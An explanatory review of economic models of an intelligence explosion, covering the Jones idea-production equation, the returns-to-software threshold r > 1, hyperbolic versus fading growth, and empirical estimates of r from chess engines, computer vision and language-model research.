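# Models of an intelligence explosion: compute growth, algorithmic progress and how the results depend on the assumed parameters

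## What these models describe and the terms they use

An intelligence explosion is accelerating progress in artificial intelligence that begins when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Better systems do better research, which produces still better systems. Economists and forecasters model this loop with equations, mostly borrowed from the economics of innovation, to work out when progress would speed up and when it would fade. The predictions depend on a few parameters that are hard to measure.

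The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), an essay by the mathematician I. J. Good that is usually dated to 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion.'"

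A feedback loop can run without speeding up growth, so "unquestionably" is too strong. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) illustrates this with a system that turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that output as new input. Inputs therefore grow by 2 units, or 1%. If output has doubled to 40 by the time inputs reach 400, reinvestment adds 4 units and inputs still grow by 1%. If output has reached only 30, growth falls to 0.75%, and if it has reached 50, growth rises to 1.25%. Growth therefore accelerates only if output more than doubles when inputs double.

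*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why fully automated AI research might still fall short of Good's intelligence explosion. Each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, and research may be limited by something that smarter AI does not supply, such as computing power for experiments. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the wider growth literature, concludes that automating research would speed up a transformation of the economy driven by automated production, but might not cause one by itself.

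### Compute and software

AI progress comes from more computing power ("compute") and better ways of using it. Developers use training compute for the final run that produces a finished model, experimental compute to test ideas before that run, and inference compute to run finished models, either for customers or, increasingly, for their own research.

Final training runs account for a small part of spending on research compute. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Epoch AI projected that the research total would rise to about $9 billion in 2025. It also reported that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple its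 2025 budget. Cunningham and colleagues looked for figures on how much inference compute the leading companies devote to research, but found none.

In these models, software means everything besides compute that makes AI better, including training methods and data. The software level, S, is the amount of useful AI output that a fixed amount of compute yields. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the compute, S doubles. Epoch AI calls this a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

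Growth in S is called algorithmic progress, and it has been fast. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Matching GPT-2 is a narrow measure of progress. For capabilities more generally, Epoch AI interprets most of the evidence as showing that the compute needed to reach a given level falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more.

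Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the software level. A developer with three times as many chips and software three times as good has nine times the effective compute. The measure is useful for comparing models across years, but it doesn't show how much of an increase came from chips and how much from software. That distinction matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion, because making more chips takes factories and money, while a better algorithm can run on the chips already in place.

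Research effort, R, combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into one quantity. Cunningham and colleagues measure its growth by weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending. Suppose a laboratory spends 30% of its budget on people, 50% on experiments and 20% on running AI researchers. If those inputs grow by 10%, 20% and 50% respectively, research effort grows by 3 + 10 + 10 = 23%. This method assumes that all the inputs act on the existing stock of software in the same way. That assumption lets economists use the record of human research to predict what AI researchers would achieve.

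An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. If 1% more research effort makes progress 0.5% faster, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling the effort makes progress about 41% faster (2 to the power 0.5 is 1.41). The elasticity of substitution, σ, is a separate quantity that measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits the total.

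### The equation for new ideas

Most of the models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised for technology in general. Leading growth theories of the early 1990s made the economy's growth rate proportional to the amount of research. On that view a growing population, and with it a growing number of researchers, ought to have made incomes grow faster and faster through the twentieth century, which did not happen. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, altered the theory to fit the record. With software in place of technology at large, the equation reads:

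dS/dt = k R^λ S^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which the software level rises. On the right, k is a constant that fixes the units. The exponent λ, the parallelization parameter, is the elasticity of progress with respect to research effort at any one moment. It is usually at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort speeds up progress by the same 41% as above.

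The last term describes how past discoveries affect new ones, and β is the difficulty parameter. (Jones writes A for S and φ for 1 − β.) Past discoveries can help by giving researchers better tools and more knowledge, which Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, calls the "standing on shoulders" effect. They can also make new discoveries harder, just as each fish caught in a pond stocked with only 100 makes the next one harder to catch. When β is below 1, the first effect is stronger and a given team adds more to S each year as S rises; when β is above 1, the second is stronger and the team adds less.

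An explosion, though, depends on the growth rate of S, which is its yearly gain as a share of its current level. Dividing the equation by S gives a growth rate of k R^λ / S^β. With research effort constant, any positive β makes this rate fall as S rises, even where past discoveries help more than they hinder. For example, if β is 0.5 and S has quadrupled, the same team adds twice as much to S each year, but to a base four times as large, so the growth rate has halved.

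Economists say that ideas get harder to find when the same research effort yields less progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research productivity fell sharply across industries, products and firms while research effort rose substantially, and that progress continued because the number of researchers grew. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

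Software's growth rate, k R^λ / S^β, stays constant only if R^λ and S^β grow at the same rate, which means S grows λ/β times as fast as R. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to software, r. If r is 1.5, research effort growing by 20% a year sustains software growth of 30% a year. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, applies this to an economy of human researchers where λ is 1, and concludes that long-run growth is proportional to population growth and that exponential growth cannot last without population growth.

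Automated research breaks that dependence on population. Once AI systems supply research effort, R rises when S does, and the equation feeds on itself.

### Fading, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The simplest version of the loop lets AI do all the research and makes research effort proportional to the software level. Substituting S for R, and choosing units so that the constant drops out, leaves

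dS/dt = S^(1+a)

where a equals λ − β, which is positive when r is above 1. The sign of a settles the long-run course of growth, because each doubling of S takes 2^(−a) times as long as the doubling before it. The table gives the length of successive doublings in months, with time scaled so that the first always takes a year.

| Doubling of S | Fading (a = −0.5) | Exponential (a = 0) | Hyperbolic (a = 0.5) |
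|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 17 | 12 | 8.5 |
| 3rd | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| 4th | 34 | 12 | 4.2 |
| 5th | 48 | 12 | 3 |
| All later doublings included | no limit | no limit | 41 |

Under fading growth, S still passes any level eventually, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time, only if a is exactly zero, which is why Cunningham and colleagues call this case a knife-edge. In the hyperbolic case, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into 41 months. The exact solution, starting from S = 1, is S = (1 − at)^(−1/a), which reaches infinity at t = 1/a.

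Human population followed something like the hyperbolic column for a long time. In Davidson and colleagues' rounded figures, it doubled from 200 million to 400 million over the 1,100 years after 0 CE, and later doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, bringing it to 6.4 billion in 2000. More people meant more farmers and more people thinking of better ways to farm. Population growth has since slowed. This supports the view that a loop of this type can accelerate for centuries, but that the acceleration eventually ends.

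### What counts as an explosion

Writers apply the word "explosion" to several different outcomes, and some disagreements about whether one is likely are really about which outcome they mean.

The mildest case is a growth rate that rises for a while, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They describe two ways the exponent a could fall. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that process becomes, the other still needs half of the original compute, so overall efficiency can at most double. A method may also have its own limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Davidson and colleagues expect any real acceleration to end in some such way, as part of an S-shaped curve, but a spurt could still be very large before it ends.

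A growth rate that rises indefinitely is a stronger claim, but it does not require the growing quantity to become infinite by any date. Trammell and Korinek consider robots that build robots while each robot's yearly output also improves. The number of robots doubles in one year, triples in the next, and so on. If output per robot improves at a steady exponential rate, the growth rate rises forever, but the number of robots is finite at every date.

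Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date, and Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this case. No real quantity becomes infinite, so that date is best read as a sign that the equation no longer applies. The fifth doubling in the table takes three months. Training a new leading model takes about as long, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). If the column were extended, the twentieth doubling would take about twelve hours. Delays that the equation leaves out, such as training time, would limit the speed of growth well before then.

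Davidson and colleagues use the term intelligence explosion broadly, for any very fast progress driven by the loop, even if automation gives one large jump in speed and no acceleration afterwards. Two economists could therefore agree on every parameter and still differ on whether an explosion is coming. The term self-sustaining acceleration avoids most of this ambiguity. It means a growth rate that keeps rising although human labour and physical compute are held fixed, and it does not require any quantity to become infinite. Cunningham and colleagues test for it at a given moment by asking whether a higher S would raise the growth rate, so the condition can hold today and lapse later. It is also a condition on software, and they point out that S could accelerate while the abilities that matter to the wider economy do not, if AI becomes very good at optimising algorithms and improves more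 slowly at other work.

When better software alone drives the acceleration, with the stock of chips fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion. AI can also improve AI by other routes. Davidson and colleagues distinguish the first three loops below by what AI improves and how long each round takes, and Cunningham and colleagues add the loop through investment:

- Software: AI finds better algorithms, data and training methods. The main delay is the roughly three months of a training run, and some refinements to finished models take much less.
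- Chip design: AI does the research that makes each chip better. Factories then need many months to adopt the new technology and build up a stock of the new chips.
- Chip production: AI and robots build more chips and more chip factories. A new factory takes years.
- Investment: more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more compute and data. Individual AI companies already grow this way.

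## The software feedback loop and when it accelerates

In the simplest version of the loop, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Research effort is then proportional to the software level, because better software lets the same chips run a larger AI workforce.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give a formula for that workforce. Once an AI system can do everything a human researcher does, the number of copies a company can run equals its inference compute multiplied by S, divided by the compute that one copy needs when S is 1. Human researchers add to the total but would soon be a tiny part of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day.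 In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. Even the low end, 2 million, is far more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

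With the number of chips fixed, doubling S doubles this workforce. So R = cS, where c is a constant that depends on how much compute the company has.

### Where the condition comes from

In the Jones equation, software grows at the rate k R^λ / S^β. Replacing R with cS turns this into k c^λ S^λ / S^β. If S equals 1 at the moment AI takes over the research, and g0 is the growth rate at that moment, all the constants collect in g0:

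g = g0 S^(λ−β)

The larger workforce raises the growth rate through λ and the harder ideas lower it through β, so the rate rises with S if λ is greater than β. This condition is usually written as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the same threshold, measuring software by the hours of human-equivalent research that a given amount of computation yields.

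The division works only if β is positive. With a negative β, ideas would get easier to find so quickly that a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) interprets r as meaning that each 1% increase in the total stock of past research, adjusted for duplicated work, changes software's growth rate by r − 1 percent. That 1% increase raises the growth rate by 0.2% at r = 1.2 and lowers it by 0.17% at r = 0.83.

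### Eth and Davidson's toy model

Much of the recent debate follows Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), who frame the problem in terms of r in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Input has to be cumulative because hiring twice as many people overnight does not double the level of technology the next morning. Two hundred people working for a year count as twice the input of a hundred people working for the same time.

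An example shows why 1 is the threshold. Suppose researchers have done 100 units of work by the time AI takes over from them, and that no work is duplicated, so λ is 1.

- If r is 1, software doubles whenever cumulative work doubles. The next three doublings of software take 100, 200 and 400 units. The workforce also doubles each time, so every doubling takes equally long.
- If r is 2, cumulative work has to rise by only 41% for software to double. The next three doublings take about 41, 59 and 83 units. The work needed grows by 41% each time while the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before.
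- If r is 0.5, cumulative work has to quadruple. The doublings take 300, 1,200 and 4,800 units, and each lasts twice as long as the one before, although the workforce has doubled.

r is useful mainly because it can be estimated directly from historical records. If the number of researchers doubled twice over a period in which software doubled three times, r is about 1.5, and there is no need to estimate λ or β separately. This helps because Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence on λ, which measures how much researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. In their simulations, they therefore draw r and λ independently and calculate β from the two.

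The number of software doublings gained from doubling cumulative input depends on whether the team grows. If a team of fixed size works until its cumulative input has doubled, software doubles 1/β times. This is more than λ/β when λ is below 1, because a team that doesn't grow creates no extra duplication. The AI workforce in the feedback loop does grow, so λ/β is the relevant figure.

### The same condition in other notations

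Apparent disagreements between papers about the condition are often only differences in notation. Whitfill and Wu use φ for 1 − β and require φ + λ > 1 when AI researchers can readily replace experimental compute. Substituting 1 − β for φ gives 1 − β + λ > 1, which is again λ > β.

More confusingly, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, the power of S in the equation for dS/dt. Both versions of r exceed 1 exactly when growth accelerates, but their values can be far apart. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2, the returns to software are 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.2. A reader who mistook the 1.2 for returns to software would think the loop was much closer to fading than it is.

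Davidson and Houlden define r as λα/β, where α is the share of software progress that comes from research labour rather than from experimental compute. They set α at 0.5 in their central case, so their r is half of λ/β. It is therefore not comparable with an r from a paper that ignores experimental compute.

### How soon growth would become infinite

To find the date at which the equation reaches infinity, add up the time that each small gain in software takes. At level S, software rises by g0 S^(1+λ−β) per year, so a small gain dS takes dS divided by that amount. When r is above 1, the time needed for all the gains from S = 1 upwards adds up to a finite total:

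t* = 1 / (β(r − 1) g0)

Here β(r − 1) equals λ − β. The parameter r determines whether the infinity exists, and its timing also depends on β and g0. The table uses a value of g0 at which software would double every six months if growth stayed at its initial rate.

| r | λ | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 | 1.125 | never |
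| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | never |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.87 | 3.6 years |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 14.4 years |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.87 | 3.6 years |

Two of the rows have an r of 1.2, yet one takes four times as long as the other. A loop with an r of 2 can arrive on the same day as a loop with an r of 1.2. (With β at 1, an r of 1.2 requires a λ of 1.2, above the usual ceiling of 1. It would mean that researchers working side by side help one another more than they duplicate one another's work.)

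The time until that date is inversely proportional to g0, so if automation makes software progress eight times faster from the start, the 3.6 years shrink to about five months. Davidson and Houlden use eight as their median for this initial speed-up. A one-off speed-up of that size could affect the first year or two more than whether r is slightly above or below 1.

In the three rows with β at 1, software that starts at the slower pace improves 3.5-fold in the first year at r = 0.83, 4-fold at r = 1 and about 5-fold at r = 1.2. An observer would struggle to tell these cases apart at that point. After three years, the improvements are 23-fold, 64-fold and about 7,400-fold. Even at r = 0.83, where growth slows, the growth rate takes more than four years to halve.

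Solving the equation for the growth rate over time gives g = g0 / (1 − t/t*), which becomes infinite at time t*. Progress runs at twice its initial speed halfway to t* and at ten times its initial speed 90% of the way there. In an example that fits this pattern, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of central estimates from three fields of AI research, and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times faster, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The equation reaches infinity at about 19 months. Nearly all of the extreme growth happens in the last two months, where the equation is least believable.

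In this family of equations, growth that keeps accelerating always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this follows from assuming that progress depends on a power of S. If dS/dt were S log S instead, growth would keep accelerating, but S would be finite at every date. This could happen if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learned a little from one another. Rising growth rates over a few months or years therefore do not establish that the hyperbolic equation is correct.

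### More copies or better copies

So far S has meant the number of researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. But much of AI progress consists of new models doing things that no number of copies of old models could do. Chan and colleagues treat these as two separate cases.

In one case, every software improvement cuts the compute needed to run a system of given ability. If S measures this inference efficiency, doubling S doubles the number of copies, and R = cS holds almost by definition. In the other case, every improvement cuts the compute needed to train a system of given ability, and the developer spends the saving on training a more capable system, so the number of copies need not change. R = cS then requires the assumption that doubling training efficiency makes the existing copies worth twice as many researchers. The condition is still r > 1 under that assumption, which Chan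 and colleagues themselves call potentially questionable.

The threshold changes if the effective workforce, R, is not proportional to S. Suppose that doubling S multiplies R by 2^m, so that R = cS^m. The growth rate is then g0 S^(mλ−β), which rises with S only if r exceeds 1/m. Whether growth accelerates therefore depends on m as well as r, and there are reasons to think m could be above or below 1.

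If training efficiency matters only because it reduces the compute needed to run models, m is probably below 1. Suppose researchers find a way to halve a model's size without losing performance. Running the model then takes half as much compute, and training it takes a quarter as much, because a model half the size also needs about half the data. A fourfold gain in training efficiency therefore only doubles the number of copies that can run, so m is 0.5 and r has to exceed 2. Other improvements reduce training and running compute equally, which makes m equal to 1. Davidson and Houlden expect a fourfold gain in training efficiency to raise running efficiency two to four times.

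Counting capability raises m. Davidson and Houlden estimate how many doublings of the workforce would be as useful as the better model that a doubling of training efficiency makes possible. Simple machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of differences in human productivity suggest about 2.5. They settle on 2, so r would only have to exceed 0.5. A measured r of 1.2 for training efficiency would fail the test if m were 0.5 but pass it easily if m were 2. There is little evidence for choosing between these values, and Davidson and Houlden call the conversion speculative.

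Their own model keeps the threshold at 1 by defining software differently. S doubles when an improvement speeds up AI research as much as doubling the number of copies would. This makes R proportional to S by definition, but it also makes S harder to measure, because historical data on training efficiency no longer measure it directly. The available estimates of r for AI research are based on training efficiency, and Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows how close the returns to inference efficiency are to those estimates.

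Chan and colleagues note that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, no exchange rate between capability and number of researchers would capture the effect of better models, which would expand research effort by more than the linear assumption implies. Ord calls growth in the number of copies an "efficiency explosion" and regards models of it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives efficiency and capability separate returns and derives from them the binding returns, which replace r and must exceed 1 for the loop to accelerate.

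Capability has no natural unit, either. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Ord points out that Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether progress counts as accelerating can therefore depend on the scale. Growth to infinity by some date is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a quantity grows without limit by that date, so does its logarithm.

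### What the model leaves out

Research needs experiments as well as researchers, but the equation R = cS leaves out experiments. Epoch AI warns that this simple model overstates the case for an explosion if better software does not greatly reduce the compute that experiments need. Davidson and Houlden use α as one way to account for this need, and they assume that extra labour can partly make up for the missing compute.

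The model also assumes that AI automates all research tasks. If people still have to do some of them, those tasks can delay the rest, no matter how many AI researchers are available.

New systems take time to train, but in the equation every improvement adds to the workforce immediately. Ord replaces the smooth equation with one that moves in steps, where each step is one round of AI improving AI. If a round adds S² to S, the smooth version reaches infinity at a finite date. The stepwise version with rounds of fixed length never does, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. It still grows extremely fast, as an exponential of an exponential. It can reach infinity only if the rounds shrink towards zero length quickly enough, which Ord considers very unlikely.

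Developers could use some of their software gains to shorten training runs. In a variant of their model, Davidson and Houlden suppose training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after five doublings of software, it now doubles after six, because one of the six goes into shortening training. Progress still accelerates, but more gradually, and their main results barely change.

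Software cannot improve forever on the same chips, so r has to fall below 1 at some point. Davidson and Houlden lower r by an equal amount with each doubling of software efficiency, until it reaches zero when software hits its limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the available doublings, and progress slows over the rest.

Finally, the equation is based on economies that grew by a few percent a year, and Chan and colleagues caution that it may not hold for enormous amounts of research labour. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, which limits how much progress adding researchers can produce.

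## Estimates of the returns to software research

Whether automated research accelerates depends largely on whether r is above or below 1. Researchers have estimated r for several kinds of software. Most central estimates fall between 0.8 and 2, and their uncertainty ranges usually include 1.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest method needs only two numbers: the growth rate of software, g_S, and the growth rate of research effort, g_R, over the same period. In the Jones equation, R^λ grows at λ g_R and S^β at β g_S. Steady growth requires these to be equal, so

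r = λ/β = g_S / g_R

When growth is not steady, the ratio gives the wrong answer. Let h be the yearly percentage change in g_S itself. The Jones equation makes h equal to λ g_R − β g_S, so

g_S / g_R = r − h / (β g_R)

The ratio is higher than r when software growth is slowing, because h is then negative, and lower than r when software growth is speeding up. Software growth can slow for years in a young field, because researchers find the easy improvements faster than hiring alone could sustain. If a team has stopped growing but still makes progress, the ratio is infinite, whatever r is.

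*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys methods for estimating these returns. It shows that simple division works well if research effort rises throughout the period and λ is large, and recommends it only for rough calculations. Better methods fit the equation to a whole series of measurements and allow for random fluctuations in progress, but few fields have such records.

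Even a record much longer than AI's may not be enough to estimate the returns to research reliably. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity in the US economy grew by 1.41% a year and research inputs by 5.15%, which gives a ratio of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues had estimated r at about 0.32 from the same data, and Erdil and colleagues get about 0.25 with a more careful fit. But productivity and research inputs rose so nearly in parallel that the 67 annual observations contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent ones would. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the measured research input had no effect on productivity.

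### Chess engines

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each new version gains, and Erdil and colleagues convert these gains into computing time. A gain of about 99 points is equivalent to doubling the engine's speed, so it counts as one doubling of software efficiency. Erdil and colleagues measure research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes. The record runs from 2013 to 2024 and has 255 measurements of the engine's efficiency.

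Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so simple division gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the full record gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, or a range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1 at two standard errors. The fitted values of λ and β are 0.39 and 0.48. With those values, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain software growth of only 19% a year. Stockfish was improving much faster, so the equation implies its growth rate should have been falling by about 17% a year. This implied decline accounts for the whole difference between 2.4 and 0.83.

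The fit also has weaknesses. Adding a small neural network to evaluate positions in 2020 produced a sudden jump in efficiency, so Erdil and colleagues had to use a model that allows for jumps. They found statistically significant evidence that testing affects progress (p = 0.004), but a model in which testing has no effect predicted the last fifth of the record almost as well. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case progress would partly cause testing. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this.

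Epoch AI gives the chess estimate the most weight because the data are better, and interprets it as weak evidence against an explosion if AI research resembles work on chess engines. It is unclear how close the resemblance is, because Stockfish has one narrow task and an exact score. The estimate also measures research input by the number of experiments and leaves out the people, whereas most of the other estimates leave out the experiments.

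### Fields closer to AI

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured research effort by counting the authors who published on each subject. The table includes two fields outside AI: SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming, which finds the best solution under linear constraints.

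| Field | Time for software to double | Period | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

One growth rate cannot determine all the parameters in the equation. Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. Their starting range for r was so wide, with a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5, that even one observation narrowed it a great deal.

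The medians are less independent of simple division than the method might suggest, because Erdil and colleagues chose starting assumptions under which steady growth in both software and research effort is typical. Division gives similar figures for the two AI fields, 1.45 for computer vision and 1.66 for reinforcement learning. In chess, where the data allowed a check, division was wrong by a factor of three. A single average growth rate is not enough to run the same check on computer vision.

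The SAT estimate is the only one whose interval lies entirely above 1, but it has the weakest measure of progress. Its two-year doubling time is inferred from the usual doubling time for hardware and a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the same method to language models in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, a 2025 Epoch AI newsletter. Using published papers to measure research effort, they estimate r at about 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. The 90% interval for language models lies above 1 but overlaps heavily with the intervals for other fields. Their computer vision estimate differs from the 1.44 in the table by much less than the uncertainty in either figure.

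### From computer vision to automated AI research

None of these fields exactly matches AI software research. Eth and Davidson estimate r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden adjust the computer vision estimate step by step to fit a company with fully automated research and a fixed stock of chips.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
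| Fine-tuning, prompting and other methods improve models after their main training | 4 |
| Experimental compute no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer try ideas on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The doubling in the second row comes from the speculative conversion between better copies and more copies. For the fifth row, Davidson and Houlden compare two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI, which held performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply 3 by 9/16 to get 1.7. The last row applies their assumption that r falls steadily as software approaches its limits, which they put about ten tenfold improvements away. Three of those improvements would arrive by 2030 and lower r by about 0.5.

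Small changes to this chain move the result across the threshold. Leaving out the second row's adjustment would give a final figure of about 0.6, and leaving out the fifth row's would give about 2.1. Davidson and Houlden set their range, 0.4 to 3.6, by dividing and multiplying the median by three. They then spread the probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of it above 1. Their estimate of about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate therefore reflects their judgement about the median and the width of the range. They say they do not put much faith in the specific numbers.

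They also estimate r using only the cost of running a model, leaving out gains in capability. This estimate starts from the same value of 1.4. Training efficiency may improve up to twice as fast as running efficiency, which lowers r to about 1. Some techniques make finished models cheaper to run, such as removing unneeded parameters or sending easy tasks to smaller models. Allowing for these brings the estimate to between 1 and 2.

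### How fast software improves

A ratio of growth rates is only as reliable as the rates used to calculate it, and published estimates of algorithmic progress in language models differ widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about 3-fold a year, a figure used in many calculations of r. It covers models from 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. With updated data, its 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 64. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also estimated 3, with an interval of 2 to 40. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

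More recent estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho gave a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Ho's 10-fold figure includes post-training, the later stages that turn a model into a useful assistant or teach it to reason at length before answering. These stages have become much more important since 2023. But developers publish so little about the compute they use for post-training that nobody has a reliable trend for it, and Ho says his guess might change from day to day.

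The estimates also measure different kinds of progress. MIRI measures catch-up progress by tracking the models that reach an existing level of capability with the least training compute so far. Their developers can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Estimates of progress usually count only the smaller model's compute. An AI company trying to build the best model in the world has no better model to copy, so catch-up progress probably overstates how fast it can improve its software.

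Statistical methods account for more of the spread. One approach fits a line to the training compute of similarly capable models over time. With few models, the slope can be implausibly steep. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would improve software about 240 million-fold in a year. The other approach fits a single equation to compute, capability and time, usually assuming that all developers have equally good software at any given date. This assumption is false, and Whitfill has argued that it could bias the estimates substantially in either direction. According to Ho, the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the published one.

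The lowest figures come from attempts to isolate improvements in the algorithms themselves. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds gains of about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, uses experiments to estimate how much individual innovations contributed to an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, the experiments and the wider literature together account for a gain of less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. Much of the rest appears only in larger training runs.

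With the same research effort, raising software progress from 3-fold to 10-fold a year increases r by a factor of only 2.1. Tripling is 1.58 doublings a year, and a tenfold gain is 3.32. Epoch AI describes the correction as "several-fold", which overstates the ratio of the two growth rates.

The two rates must also cover the same period and the same work. Ho thinks progress may have sped up recently, so it would be a mistake to divide the current rate of progress by the growth of research effort over the past decade. He also suspects that better data explains most of the improvement. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025. An estimate that counts the gains from this data but leaves out the work of the people who produced it will overstate r.

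### What counts as research effort

The choice of input can move r across the threshold even when the estimate of software progress stays the same. For example, Ho and Whitfill give figures for OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year (1.23 doublings), while its spending on compute grew 3.7-fold a year (1.88 doublings). They take software progress to be 3-fold a year (1.58 doublings).

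If research effort means only staff, r is 1.58 divided by 1.23, or 1.29. To include compute as well, Ho and Whitfill weight it by its share of research spending, which they estimate at about 67%. Research effort then doubles 0.67 × 1.88 + 0.33 × 1.23 = 1.66 times a year, and r is 1.58 divided by 1.66, or 0.95.

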